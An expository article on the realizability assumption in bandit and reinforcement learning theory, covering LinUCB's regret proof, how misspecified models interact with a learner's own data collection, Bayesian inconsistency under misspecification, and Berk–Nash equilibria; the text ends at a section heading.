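# The realizability assumption in bandits and reinforcement learning, and how well decisions survive a wrong model

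## Realizability, regret and the saying that all models are wrong

Algorithms that learn to make decisions usually rely on a model that predicts the reward of each available action from measured features. The algorithm uses these predictions to choose an action, then adjusts the model when it receives the reward. Realizability is the assumption that one of the models available to the algorithm gives the true average reward of every action in every situation. Most proofs that these algorithms do nearly as well as the best possible choice assume realizability.

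Few people believe that realizability holds in any real problem. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) write in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, "Realizability is never true in practice!" Engineers still use algorithms whose proofs assume it, often with good results. How relevant the proofs are to those results depends on how the algorithms perform when the model is slightly or very wrong, which varies a great deal from problem to problem.

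### Bandits and regret

The basic problem is the bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. Robbins introduced it in 1952. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine, and researchers call the actions arms.

A news page is a good running example because one of the best-known algorithms started there. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) worked on the main story position of Yahoo's front page, which held one article at a time. Human editors kept a pool of candidates, refreshed every hour. When a visitor arrives, the system picks an article for her, and the reward is 1 if she clicks on it and 0 if she doesn't. An article's average reward is therefore its click-through rate. The system never finds out whether the visitor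 would have clicked on a different article, and this missing information separates bandits from ordinary prediction.

Yahoo also had some information about its visitors. In an example from Li and colleagues, a teenage boy is more likely to read about iPods than about retirement plans. A contextual bandit is a problem in which the learner sees some information, called the context, before each choice. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context.

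A greedy policy always picks the action that the current model rates highest. It may never again show an article that drew no clicks from its first few readers, even if that article is the best in the pool, so the learner must sometimes show articles that look worse. The simplest way to do this is ε-greedy, which shows a random article on a small fraction ε of visits and the greedy choice on the rest. This ε is unrelated to the error ε defined below.

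Regret measures how well all this goes. It is the total reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best action:

R(T) = sum over rounds t = 1, …, T of (expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the action chosen).

If the best article for a reader has a click rate of 5% and the system shows her one with 3%, regret goes up by 0.02. A system that makes this mistake on every visit loses 20,000 clicks in a million visits, and its regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of visits, T. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison state the usual goal that R(T)/T should go to zero, which is called sublinear regret. A typical good guarantee has regret growing like √T, so the average loss per visit shrinks tenfold when the number of visits grows a hundredfold.

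Choices on a real page can also affect later visits. A reader shown celebrity gossip three days in a row may stop coming for the politics. A Markov decision process (MDP) covers such cases because its actions also change the state from which the learner makes later choices. The learner tries to estimate a value function Q(s, a), the expected total future reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Q⋆ is the value function of the best policy. A contextual bandit is an MDP with H = 1, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

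### The assumption stated exactly

Before it sees any data, a learner needs a model class F, the set of reward functions that it can represent. Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012), in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, give the assumption in a general form. Each member f of F takes a context x and an action a and returns a predicted reward f(x, a). Realizability holds if F contains a function f⋆ such that

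E[r(a) | x] = f⋆(x, a) for every context x and every action a.

Individual clicks can be arbitrarily random, because the model only has to match the average click rate. But it has to match that rate for every pairing of reader and article, including pairings that a sensible website would never show.

The assumption also does a second job that is easy to miss. Every f in the class produces a policy, namely the greedy choice under f, and Agarwal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that F can produce. If f⋆ is in F, that policy picks the truly best article for every reader, so competing with the best policy in the set and competing with the best action come to the same thing. Without f⋆ the two goals come apart. An algorithm can then match the best policy in its set and still fall short of the best action forever. (Agnostic learning, which assumes no true model, settles for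 the first goal.)

When realizability fails, the class is misspecified. The usual measure of misspecification is the uniform error. Liu and colleagues define a class as having uniform error at most ε if it contains some f with |f − f₀| ≤ ε for every action and context, where f₀ is the true reward function.

Take an invented article A whose click rate depends on the reader's age, and a learner that can only represent straight lines in age.

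| Reader's age | True click rate of A | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 3.5% |
| 40 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 60 | 4% | 5.5% |

No line passes through all three true rates. The line in the table is off by 1.5 percentage points at each of them, and no other line has a smaller largest error, so ε is 1.5 points.

Adding features would fix this. A learner with a separate feature for each age group fits the three rates exactly, and one with a separate feature for every pairing of reader type and article satisfies realizability by construction. But the second learner has to learn every pairing from scratch. Regret bounds for linear models grow with the number of features d, so adding features to make realizability more plausible also weakens the guarantee.

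For MDPs, the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) distinguish three kinds of realizability, in which the class contains the true model of the environment, the optimal value function, or the optimal policy. The value-function version is perhaps the most common, and *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) states it as the requirement that the function class F contain Q⋆.

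For many algorithms, it is not enough to assume that F contains Q⋆. These algorithms work backwards, fitting the values at one step to the reward plus their own estimated values at the next step. Errors in the next-step estimate carry over into the target of that fit, so the target is usually not Q⋆. The proofs therefore also need Bellman completeness, which means that whichever function in F is used as the next-step estimate, the resulting target is also in F. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function to a class that satisfies this condition can break it, although we wouldn't expect one more candidate to make learning much harder.

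### LinUCB, and the step where its proof needs the truth

Li and colleagues built the LinUCB algorithm for Yahoo. It fits a linear reward model and picks the action with the highest plausible reward under that model (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). For each article a, it keeps a d-by-d matrix A, which starts as the identity, and a vector b, which starts at zero. When a visitor with feature vector x arrives, LinUCB takes four steps.

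1. It computes the coefficients θ̂ = A⁻¹b for each article. This is a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large coefficients, and x·θ̂ is the predicted click rate.
2. It computes a width, √(x·A⁻¹x), which is large when few similar readers have seen the article.
3. It shows the article with the largest value of x·θ̂ + α × width, where α is a constant that sets how much weight uncertainty gets.
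4. It observes the click or its absence, r, and updates the chosen article's record: A gains xxᵀ and b gains r·x.

In the simpler of the two versions that Li and colleagues tested, x had six entries. Five gave the reader's degree of membership in each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant.

The third step is optimistic. An article may score high because it is good, in which case showing it loses nothing, or only because its estimate is uncertain, in which case showing it narrows the interval and lowers the score. Proving that this works takes care, because the algorithm's past observations determine what data it collects next. The interval that Li and colleagues used relies on an independence condition that such feedback can break.

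*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives a proof that allows any order of choices. In its version of the problem, each action is a feature vector x and all actions share one coefficient vector. Later papers also call this version LinUCB. The proof assumes realizability for linear functions, meaning that there is a vector θ⋆ such that the expected reward of x is x·θ⋆, whatever happened before.

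The fit comes first. Write V for the matrix λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which records the directions in which the learner has data (λ is the size of the penalty). The least-squares estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the reward in round i. Every yᵢ equals xᵢ·θ⋆ plus noise, so substituting and cancelling leaves

θ̂ − θ⋆ = V⁻¹ Σ xᵢ·(noise in round i) − λV⁻¹θ⋆.

The only errors in the estimate are accumulated noise, which averages to zero no matter which actions the learner took, and a small term from the penalty.

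Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this to derive a confidence set consisting of all θ with (θ − θ̂)·V(θ − θ̂) ≤ β. The set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, thin in directions with plenty of data and long in directions with little. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it contains θ⋆ in every round simultaneously, with a radius √β that grows only like √(d log t).

The algorithm then searches over all pairs of a θ in the ellipsoid and an available action x, and takes the pair with the largest x·θ. Call the winner (θ̃, xₜ). It plays xₜ. (For a given x, the largest x·θ over the ellipsoid is x·θ̂ plus √β times the width, which is the score in the list above.) If x⋆ is the truly best action, the regret of the round satisfies

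x⋆·θ⋆ − xₜ·θ⋆ ≤ xₜ·θ̃ − xₜ·θ⋆.

**This inequality is where the proof uses realizability.** It holds because the algorithm picked the pair with the highest value from a set that included (θ⋆, x⋆), and the set included that pair only if θ⋆ lies in the confidence set. The step also removes x⋆, an action that the learner may never have tried. The right side is now the difference between the values of xₜ, the action the learner took, under two parameters in the ellipsoid. That difference is at most 2√β times the width of xₜ.

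The rest of the proof bounds the sum of the widths. Playing an action with a large width adds to V in that direction, so large widths cannot keep recurring. The squared widths, each capped at 1, add up over T rounds to at most a constant times d log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths themselves add up to about √(T · d log T). Multiplying by the radius √(d log T) gives regret of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of actions K. One factor of √d comes from the radius of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore.

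Now suppose that no θ⋆ exists. Let θ° be the best linear approximation, with uniform error ε. Each reward is xᵢ·θ° plus noise plus a discrepancy mᵢ of size up to ε, which adds a term V⁻¹ Σ xᵢmᵢ to the estimate. The discrepancies are fixed features of the actions, so they need not average out. In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, this term can grow like ε√t, while the radius grows like √(log t), so the ellipsoid can eventually exclude θ°. Even if it doesn't, x⋆·θ° can differ from the true reward of the best action by up to ε. Either problem removes the justification for the inequality, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

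This leaves no bound on LinUCB's regret. The algorithm may still do well on such a problem, or it may suffer linear regret, as it does on some problems whose rewards are nearly linear.

Much of the later work on these algorithms makes them depend more heavily on realizability. *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2023) describes how optimism reduces a bandit problem to building confidence sets for the unknown reward function, with smaller sets giving stronger guarantees. Smaller sets also leave less room for error when the true function is slightly outside the model class.

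The same step appears in algorithms that don't use linear models. Agarwal and colleagues analyse Regressor Elimination, which starts with a finite class F and discards functions that predict badly. Its proof requires that the algorithm never discard f⋆. Under any mix of actions, the expected squared error of another function f exceeds that of f⋆ by exactly the average of (f − f⋆)², so f⋆ can fit the data worse than another function only by chance. This lets the algorithm use a strict threshold, discarding any function whose average squared error after t rounds is more than a constant times log(t)/t above the lowest. If F doesn't contain the true function, the best approximation in F can predict worse than another function on the mix of actions that the learner happened to play, and the algorithm then discards it permanently.

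### Why theorists keep the assumption

Much of the reason is computational. A website has to choose an article while the page loads, and LinUCB does this with standard regression, using computation per visit that grows linearly with the number of articles and at most cubically with the number of features. When Li and colleagues surveyed the alternatives in 2010, the main general method without a reward model was EXP4, which keeps a weight on each policy in a set. Its regret was also of order √T, but its running time could be exponential in the number of features. Epoch-greedy needed less computation than EXP4 but had a weaker regret guarantee, of order T^(2/3).

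Realizability can also help when there are many actions. The best agnostic bounds, as Agarwal and colleagues report them, grow like √(KT log N) for K actions, T rounds and N policies, which is a poor guarantee for an advertiser with a huge stock of ads. Linear bandits largely avoid the factor √K because linearity ties the actions together. Realizability alone doesn't guarantee this improvement. Agarwal and colleagues construct classes in which realizability holds and every algorithm still has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithms in N and K. In these classes each function rates one action slightly above the rest in each context, so learning about one action reveals little about the others. For other classes, chosen to make the functions easy to tell apart, their algorithm has regret that doesn't grow with T or K.

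In MDPs, realizability is assumed for a different reason again. Errors made at one step feed into the next, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* describes the main role of realizability there as limiting how much those errors grow.

Liu and colleagues call the assumption an "elephant in the room" but grant that the argument for it is legitimate, because all known attempts to drop it had ended in regret that grows linearly with T. This gives theorists a reason to like the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. Harvard's *LinUCB*, a set of course slides from spring 2026, still sets up the problem by assuming that the expected reward is linear in the action.

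The Yahoo work shows that an algorithm can do well even when its realizability assumption is false. LinUCB models click rates as a linear function of reader features. Such a function can predict rates below 0 or above 1, and nobody would expect real readers to follow one exactly. On a log of more than 33 million events, LinUCB still got 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored who the reader was. A wrong model of readers was therefore better than none, though this comparison doesn't measure how many more clicks a correct model would have got.

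### What Box meant by useful

People who defend wrong models tend to quote the statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong, but some are useful. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) quote it in the introduction to *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, their paper on misspecified bandits, and credit Box's 1976 paper "Science and Statistics". The words "all models are wrong" do appear in that paper, where Box argues for simple models. He also describes science there as "a motivated iteration between theory and practice", in a passage reproduced on the quotation site WIST.

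The half about usefulness came a little later, as a section heading in Box's *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), a paper he had first read at a US Army workshop on robust statistics in April 1978. The most quoted form, "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful", is from page 424 of a 1987 book by Box and Norman Draper. A sharper variant, about how wrong models have to be before they stop being useful, also circulates. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) reports that this variant is not on page 424, where several websites put it. WIST lists a second wording on page 74.

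Box's 1979 paper illustrates the saying with the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which holds exactly for no real gas but is often a very good approximation. Box writes that the question for such a model is "Is the model illuminating and useful?" and that there is no need to ask whether it is true.

He then suggests a way to find out. The error that a wrong assumption causes in the final answer is roughly the size of the discrepancy multiplied by the rate at which the answer changes as the assumption changes. A small discrepancy can therefore do more harm than a large one if the answer is more sensitive to it. His example is data whose distribution is more or less peaked than the normal curve. Bartlett's test, which compares the variances of several groups, is extremely sensitive to this difference, while the usual tests that compare the groups' means are barely affected. The same wrong model can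 thus be useful for one purpose and useless for another, so to judge a model we need to know its purpose as well as how wrong it is. The statistician David Hand includes choosing an action and making a decision among the purposes a model can serve, in a passage that Grogan-Kaylor (2024) reproduces in *Building Statistical Models*.

Box did not excuse careless modelling, which is easy to miss when only his slogan is quoted. He wanted the investigator to fit a model, look for faults in it by examining the residuals (what the model failed to predict), and revise it. He also warned that this check can fail, because fitting chooses the parameters that make the residuals show as little sign of trouble as possible, which tends to hide the faults of a wrong model. In one published example that he cites, ignoring the correlation between successive observations inflated the test statistics by an order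 of magnitude. LinUCB, as written, refits its coefficients after every click but never checks whether a linear model is appropriate. The residuals needed for that check are also scarce, because the algorithm has them only for the articles it showed.

### Wrong about values, right about actions

The purpose of a bandit algorithm is to pick good actions, and regret measures how well it does so. Predicting rewards is only a means to that end. Banerjee and Gopalan start from the observation that the estimated rewards can be badly wrong and the best action will still rank first, as long as its estimate is higher than the others. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that it should be enough for the model to separate good actions from bad ones.

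In Box's terms, errors in predicted rewards pass to the chosen action at a rate of zero as long as the best action is still ranked first. Once another action is ranked first, the learner loses the whole suboptimality gap Δ, the difference in true expected reward between the best action and the one it picks.

In the example with three age groups, suppose article A competes with an article B whose click rate is the same for everyone. The model then fits B exactly, and the learner uses the best straight line for A.

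If B's rate is 1%, A is better at every age, and the line also ranks A above B at every age. Regret is zero, although every prediction about A is wrong by 1.5 points. If B's rate is 3%, 20-year-olds should see B, since only 2% of them click on A. The line predicts 3.5% for A, so they see A instead, and the chance of a click is one point lower on each of their visits for as long as the page runs. If B's rate is 5%, the line leads to the right choice for 20-year-olds but the wrong one for the other two groups. The 40-year-olds see B although they prefer A, and the 60-year-olds see A although they prefer B.

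The uniform error is 1.5 points in all three cases, so ε alone cannot distinguish them. But if the best action leads every other by more than 2ε, predictions that are each off by at most ε will still rank it first. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With B at 1%, the gap for 20-year-olds is one point, which is less than ε, yet the choice is right because the error there happens to raise A's estimate.

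The example makes the learner's task easier by giving it the best line. A real learner fits its line to the readers who have seen the article so far. If those readers are all 20 or 40 years old, the fitted line runs through 2% and 6% and predicts 10% for a 60-year-old.

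## Simulations in which the learner's own choices spoil its model

Showing article A to more readers aged 20 and 40 would not correct the learner's prediction that 10% of 60-year-olds will click on it, because the extra data would only estimate the same line more precisely. If all three age groups see the article equally often, least squares instead predicts 3%, 4% and 5% for ages 20, 40 and 60. If only the 40- and 60-year-olds see it, the fitted line slopes downwards and gives 8% for a 20-year-old. The predictions differ because the mix of readers in the data changes, while the readers' tastes stay the same.

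With a realizable class, every mix that covers enough cases would lead to the same answer, because the true function fits best on all of them. With a wrong model, least squares converges to the member f of the class that minimises

sum over contexts x and actions a of p(x, a) · (f(x, a) − f₀(x, a))²,

where f₀ is the true reward function and p(x, a) is the share of the data with that context and action. Statisticians call the parameter of this best-fitting member the pseudo-true parameter. A different p puts the weight on different errors, and so gives a different pseudo-true parameter.

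This holds beyond least squares. In 1966 Berk proved that a Bayesian learner with a wrong model concentrates its belief on the member of its model class closest to the truth, and in 1982 White showed that a broad family of likelihood-based estimates has the same limit. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the true distribution's log-probability exceeds the model's. For normal noise of fixed variance, minimising this divergence is the same as minimising squared error.

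Berk's theorem assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, dropped that assumption for a learner who picks her own actions. They proved that her beliefs eventually concentrate on models that fit almost as well as possible when the fit for each action is weighted by how often she has taken it so far. The result holds even if those frequencies never converge.

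A bandit algorithm also partly controls p, because its model determines which actions it takes, and those actions produce the data for its next model.

### A step function and a straight line

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, built a small example in which this feedback ruins a policy that was already optimal. The context x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 gives an average reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and no reward otherwise. Action 2 always gives a reward of 0.5. The best policy takes action 1 when x is above 0.5 and action 2 when it is below, for an average reward of 0.75 per round. The learner fits a straight line in x to each action's rewards.

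The line for action 2 is exact, but no line can fit the jump in action 1, so the uniform error ε is 0.5. The suboptimality gap is also 0.5 at every x, which is only half the 2ε that would guarantee the right ranking.

Evenly collected data still give the right ranking. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x with the reward, 1/8, divided by the variance of x, 1/12, or 1.5. The line also passes through the average point (0.5, 0.5), so it is 1.5x − 0.25. Its predictions are poor in places (at x = 0 it predicts a reward of −0.25), but it crosses 0.5 exactly at x = 0.5, so a greedy learner using this line makes the best choice in every context.

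Suppose the learner now follows that policy and refits its model to the resulting data. It takes action 1 only when x is above 0.5, where that action's average reward is always 1. The best-fitting line through those rewards is the constant 1, so the learner then takes action 1 everywhere. On half of all rounds it gets nothing when it could have had 0.5, an average loss of 0.25 per round. Its average reward drops to 0.5 per round, the same as if it had ignored x and always taken action 2.

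A little random exploration doesn't fix this. The middle row of the table shows a learner that follows the optimal policy but makes one choice in ten at random. The table gives the losses from choosing greedily under the new line.

| Where the data on action 1 come from | Fitted line | Learner then takes action 1 when | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts equally often | 1.5x − 0.25 | x is above 0.5 | 0 |
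| Optimal policy, 10% of choices random | 0.73x + 0.42 | x is above 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Optimal policy only | 1 | always | 0.25 |

In the middle row, 19 out of every 20 observations of action 1 still come from the upper half of the contexts, so they mostly determine the fit. Epsilon-FALCON, the remedy that Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose, therefore forces the model to stay close to one fitted only to data from the random choices.

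They also ran LinUCB on the example, with a noise variance of 0.01, refitting the model after every 100 observations. In the run whose fitted lines they plot, the estimates came close to the best line after a few hundred observations, then moved away again as the learner kept acting on them. Averaged over 100 runs, regret per period fell and then rose.

LinUCB's confidence widths don't protect it here, even though the learner has little data on action 1 below 0.5. The widths measure only how far noise could have moved the line, assuming that a line is right. Two well-separated points determine a line everywhere, so thousands of observations above 0.5 also narrow the widths below 0.5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct further examples in which the best model's mean squared error is arbitrarily small, yet data from the optimal policy still make LinUCB's intervals shrink around a policy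 with high regret.

In the step example, the later loss comes from how the learner collects its data, not from a model class too limited to express good choices. The class of straight lines contains a pair that gives the optimal policy, and a learner with evenly collected data finds that pair.

The same three researchers tried a second algorithm on the problem in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021). FALCON+, which Simchi-Levi and Xu designed, has an optimal regret guarantee under realizability. It works in epochs that double in length, and for each new epoch it fits a model to the data of the previous one. It then takes each action other than its favourite with probability

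1 / (K + γ × predicted shortfall),

where the shortfall is how far the action's predicted reward lies below the favourite's, and γ grows from epoch to epoch. With two actions, γ = 100 and a predicted shortfall of 0.5, the learner tries the other action about once in 52 rounds.

In 50 simulations with much more noise (variance 1), individual runs swung between very good and very bad epochs. In a good epoch, the learner had a model close to the best line and chose almost perfectly, which left it with skewed data and a bad model for the next epoch. In the bad epoch, it took action 1 in many contexts where it shouldn't have, and those mistakes supplied the missing data, so the next fit was good again. Average regret across runs fell in the early epochs and later began to rise.

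The timing follows from γ. While the learner still explores a lot, compared with the size of the model's average error, regret falls as fast as it would under realizability. Once exploration drops below that level, the proof no longer rules out an increase. FALCON+ reduces its exploration on a schedule that would be right if the only thing left to learn were the effect of noise. (Safe-FALCON, their modified version, watches for a drop in rewards and goes back to an earlier policy.)

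### Getting stuck on the worse arm

In the step example the learner keeps collecting data on both actions. A wrong model can also make the learner abandon the better action. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) give an example in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, which Liu and colleagues credit as the first study of such bandits with a fixed set of actions. The example has two arms and one feature, which equals 1 for the first arm and 2 for the second. The algorithm is the version of LinUCB that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analysed, also known as OFUL.

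A linear model with coefficient θ predicts θ for arm 1 and 2θ for arm 2. Suppose the true average rewards are −1 and 1 (invented numbers that fit the construction). If the learner has mostly played arm 1, it estimates θ near −1 and predicts −2 for arm 2, so it plays arm 1 again. Because the model fits arm 1 perfectly, the rewards the learner observes don't reveal the error, and it keeps earning 2 less per round than it would from arm 2.

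Fitting the model to data from arm 2 alone gives θ = 0.5, and an equal mix of data from both arms gives θ = 0.2. Both estimates rank arm 2 first. The outcome therefore depends on where the learner begins, which is a weakness of the example. The proof assumes that the learner plays arm 1 almost all the time at the start. An optimistic learner with no data would try arm 2 first, because a high θ implies twice the reward there, and with these rewards it would probably keep playing arm 2.

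With other rewards, the learner gets stuck without any such help. If arm 1 has reward −1 and arm 2 has reward −0.5, the learner starts with arm 2, estimates θ at about −0.25, switches to arm 1 and never goes back. But here every possible mix of data gives a negative θ, which ranks arm 1 first, so the failure comes from the model class and better data would not fix it.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran larger simulations, with 1,000 arms, 20 features and 1,000 repetitions. They compared OFUL with UCB, a standard algorithm that ignores the features and estimates each arm's reward separately. OFUL did better when rewards were linear, but UCB did better when every arm's reward deviated from the linear model by more than 2. The features and average rewards in the basic design lay between 0 and 1, so that deviation is huge and OFUL's worse performance is unsurprising.

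Their other test has a more realistic model error. They grouped 20,000 records from a public Yahoo search-ranking dataset into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an arm whose reward was its average rating. A linear regression on 50 features had an average error of 0.15 and a maximum error of 0.67, compared with a typical reward of 1.13. OFUL still had higher regret than UCB, and the result was similar with 800 clusters.

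This is evidence that moderate non-linearity in real ratings can make using features worse than ignoring them. It is weaker evidence that OFUL's own choices spoiled its model, because Ghosh and colleagues don't report which arm the best linear fit to evenly collected data would have picked. If that fit also picks a poor arm, OFUL would have failed even if its choices had not affected its data.

Their remedy is to test the model before relying on it. The learner plays a few arms repeatedly, predicts the reward of one from the rest, and drops the features if the prediction is wrong. On the Yahoo data, the test worked with 70 plays per arm, but regret was high for the first 3,570 rounds. With 10 plays per arm, the test did not detect the non-linearity, and the learner kept using OFUL.

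### A posterior that goes wrong on its own

So far the learner's estimates have converged to the pseudo-true parameter for the data, as theory predicts, and the problem has been the data themselves. Bayesian estimates can also fail to reach that parameter in any reasonable time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with ordinary regressions in which nobody chooses actions and every observation comes from the same distribution.

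In the main experiment, the true outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four features, plus noise. The learner isn't told how many features matter, so it spreads its prior over models with 0 to 50 of them. These models all wrongly assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Half of the observations are easy points, where all features and the outcome are exactly zero, and the other half have noise of variance 1/20.

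This class is realizable by the definition used for bandits, since it contains the true average outcome for every set of features. The easy points also lie exactly on the function the learner is looking for, so one would expect them to be harmless.

When the noise assumption was wrong, the Bayesian learner put its belief in models with far too many features. Averaged over 30 runs, its squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best model in the class. It was also overconfident about its own accuracy. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and recovery took much longer when it had up to 100 features to choose from. When the noise assumption was correct, the same method did very well and the extra features did no damage.

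This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted mixture of its models, and the mixture can represent noise that varies between points, which no single model can. Many over-complicated models that agree at the easy points and disagree elsewhere behave together roughly like one model with little noise at the easy points and a lot elsewhere, which describes the data well. The mixture therefore beats the best single model on log-probability, the usual Bayesian score, and the learner keeps using it. But the individual models in the mixture are poor, and so is their average as a prediction of the outcome.

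Grünwald and van Ommen fix this by making the learner update more slowly. They raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η between 0 and 1, where η = 1 is ordinary Bayes and η = 0 means no learning. To choose η, their SafeBayes method goes through the data in order with each candidate value and predicts each new observation from the current posterior. It uses single models drawn from that posterior, which removes the reward for mixing models, and keeps the η with the smallest total loss. In one example with polynomial curves, it chose an η of about 0.4.

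SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong, and only slightly worse in the main experiment when the assumption was right. With the wrong assumption, it needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model, which is reasonable because half of the observations carry almost no information.

The experiments suggest, but don't prove, that ordinary Bayes would never recover with an unlimited number of features. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setting as "very 'evilly chosen'" and say that whether similar things happen in real-world data needs further study. A bandit learner that uses a posterior to decide what to explore can therefore be badly wrong even before its choices skew the data.

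### Economists' version of the loop

Economists have studied the same feedback in people and firms since the 1970s, with examples such as a company that estimates demand for its product but leaves out its competitors' prices. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave these examples a common form. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a way of behaving, together with a belief, that satisfies two conditions:

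1. The behaviour is the best one if the belief is true.
2. The belief is the closest fit, within the person's model class, to the data that this behaviour generates.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This reduces to a Nash equilibrium if the model class contains the true model and the data can identify it.

For the step function, suppose a greedy learner takes action 1 whenever x is above some cutoff c. For this to be an equilibrium, the least-squares line through the rewards it sees must cross 0.5 exactly at c. Solving for c gives 2 − √2.5, or about 0.419. Between 0.419 and 0.5 the learner takes action 1 and gets no reward, and these failures are just frequent enough to keep the line from flattening out. The learner therefore keeps losing about 0.04 per round indefinitely, though this is much less than the worst-case loss of 0.25.

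This probably explains why the two algorithms behave differently in the simulations. LinUCB keeps all its data, so the mix changes slowly and can drift towards such a point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do report that LinUCB can converge to a suboptimal solution on this example. FALCON+ discards all data except the last epoch's, so it keeps overshooting.

Esponda and Pouzo's own example of a learner that can't settle on one action is a monopolist who charges either 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price is much better, earning 68 on average instead of 20. She correctly believes that demand is a straight line, a − b × price, but she is wrongly sure that a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4.

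If she always charges 2, the closest line she can believe in has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts the 34 sales exactly, but it also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so she raises her price. If she always charges 10, she sees only 2 sales, and every line that fits this makes the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and she believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so that both prices would bring in the same revenue. She gives up about 1.3 per period, or 2% of what she could earn.

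Esponda and colleagues show that in examples like this, the learner may switch actions forever while the share of time she spends on each one converges. They also find cases in which the shares do not converge.

In one example, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, although each performance depends only on chance. Whatever she does, students who did badly tend to do better next time, and students who did well tend to do worse. If she doesn't allow for this, she concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it. In equilibrium she criticises even some above-average performances, and the less she minds being unfair, the more of them she criticises.

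Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) found a case in which learning makes decisions steadily worse. The learner is overconfident about her ability and uses her results to learn about something else, such as how much effort raises output. In an invented example, output equals ability plus effort times a rate, and the true rate is 1. She wants to maximize output minus half the square of her effort, so the best effort equals the rate. She overestimates her ability by 0.2. At an effort of 1, her output is 0.2 lower than she expected, and since she is sure of her ability, she decides that the rate must be 0.8. She cuts her effort to 0.8. The same shortfall of 0.2 is now spread over less effort, so she lowers her estimate to 0.75, cuts her effort again, and eventually settles at about 0.72.

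Underconfidence is less harmful. If she errs by 0.2 in the other direction, her first estimate of the rate is 1.2, which then moves back to about 1.17. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) calls learning self-defeating when the learner is overconfident and self-correcting when she is underconfident. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) proves that more overconfidence means less effort in equilibrium even when people take the future into account.

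The loop can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo's taxpayer wrongly believes that the marginal tax rate is constant but still chooses the right effort. Liu and colleagues prove that LinUCB has sublinear regret if the model's error shrinks with the suboptimality gap. The step function violates that condition. Just above x = 0.5, action 1 is best, so its gap is zero, but the line fitted to evenly collected data is off by almost 0.5.

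### How much a constructed example proves

The designer of such a simulation knows the true reward of every action, and so can measure regret exactly and rerun the learner on evenly collected data. In the step function example, the rerun shows what caused the failure. With a log from a real website, it generally isn't possible to measure regret exactly or to do such a rerun, because the log lacks the rewards of articles that readers didn't see.

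But the builder of a simulation also chooses the problem, and the results can depend heavily on its details. The 100 runs of LinUCB and the 50 of FALCON+ average out the noise within one problem, but more runs would not show what happens on other problems. A learner with one extra feature, marking whether x is above 0.5, would have no trouble with the step function. When Grünwald and van Ommen scattered their easy points slightly instead of putting them all at zero, the same failures appeared on a smaller scale. With a different standard prior, ordinary Bayes worked quite well, but it failed again when they increased the share of easy points.

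## Worst-case proofs for bandits with a nearly linear reward

A simulation shows how one algorithm does on one problem, but a proof can cover many. A lower bound shows that every possible algorithm does badly on at least one problem of a given kind, and an upper bound shows that a particular algorithm does acceptably on all of them. For bandits with nearly linear rewards, the two bounds almost match. If every reward is within ε of a linear function of d features, a learner can use few trials to find an action whose reward is within about ε√d of the best. For some sets of features, no learner can do much better with few trials.

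Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, proved both results, starting from a problem without noise. The learner knows the features of K actions. It can query any action and see that action's exact average reward, so it never needs to query the same action twice. Eventually it stops and names an action. The lower bound is more striking without noise, because the difficulty can't come from having too little data on each action.

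### A needle in a haystack

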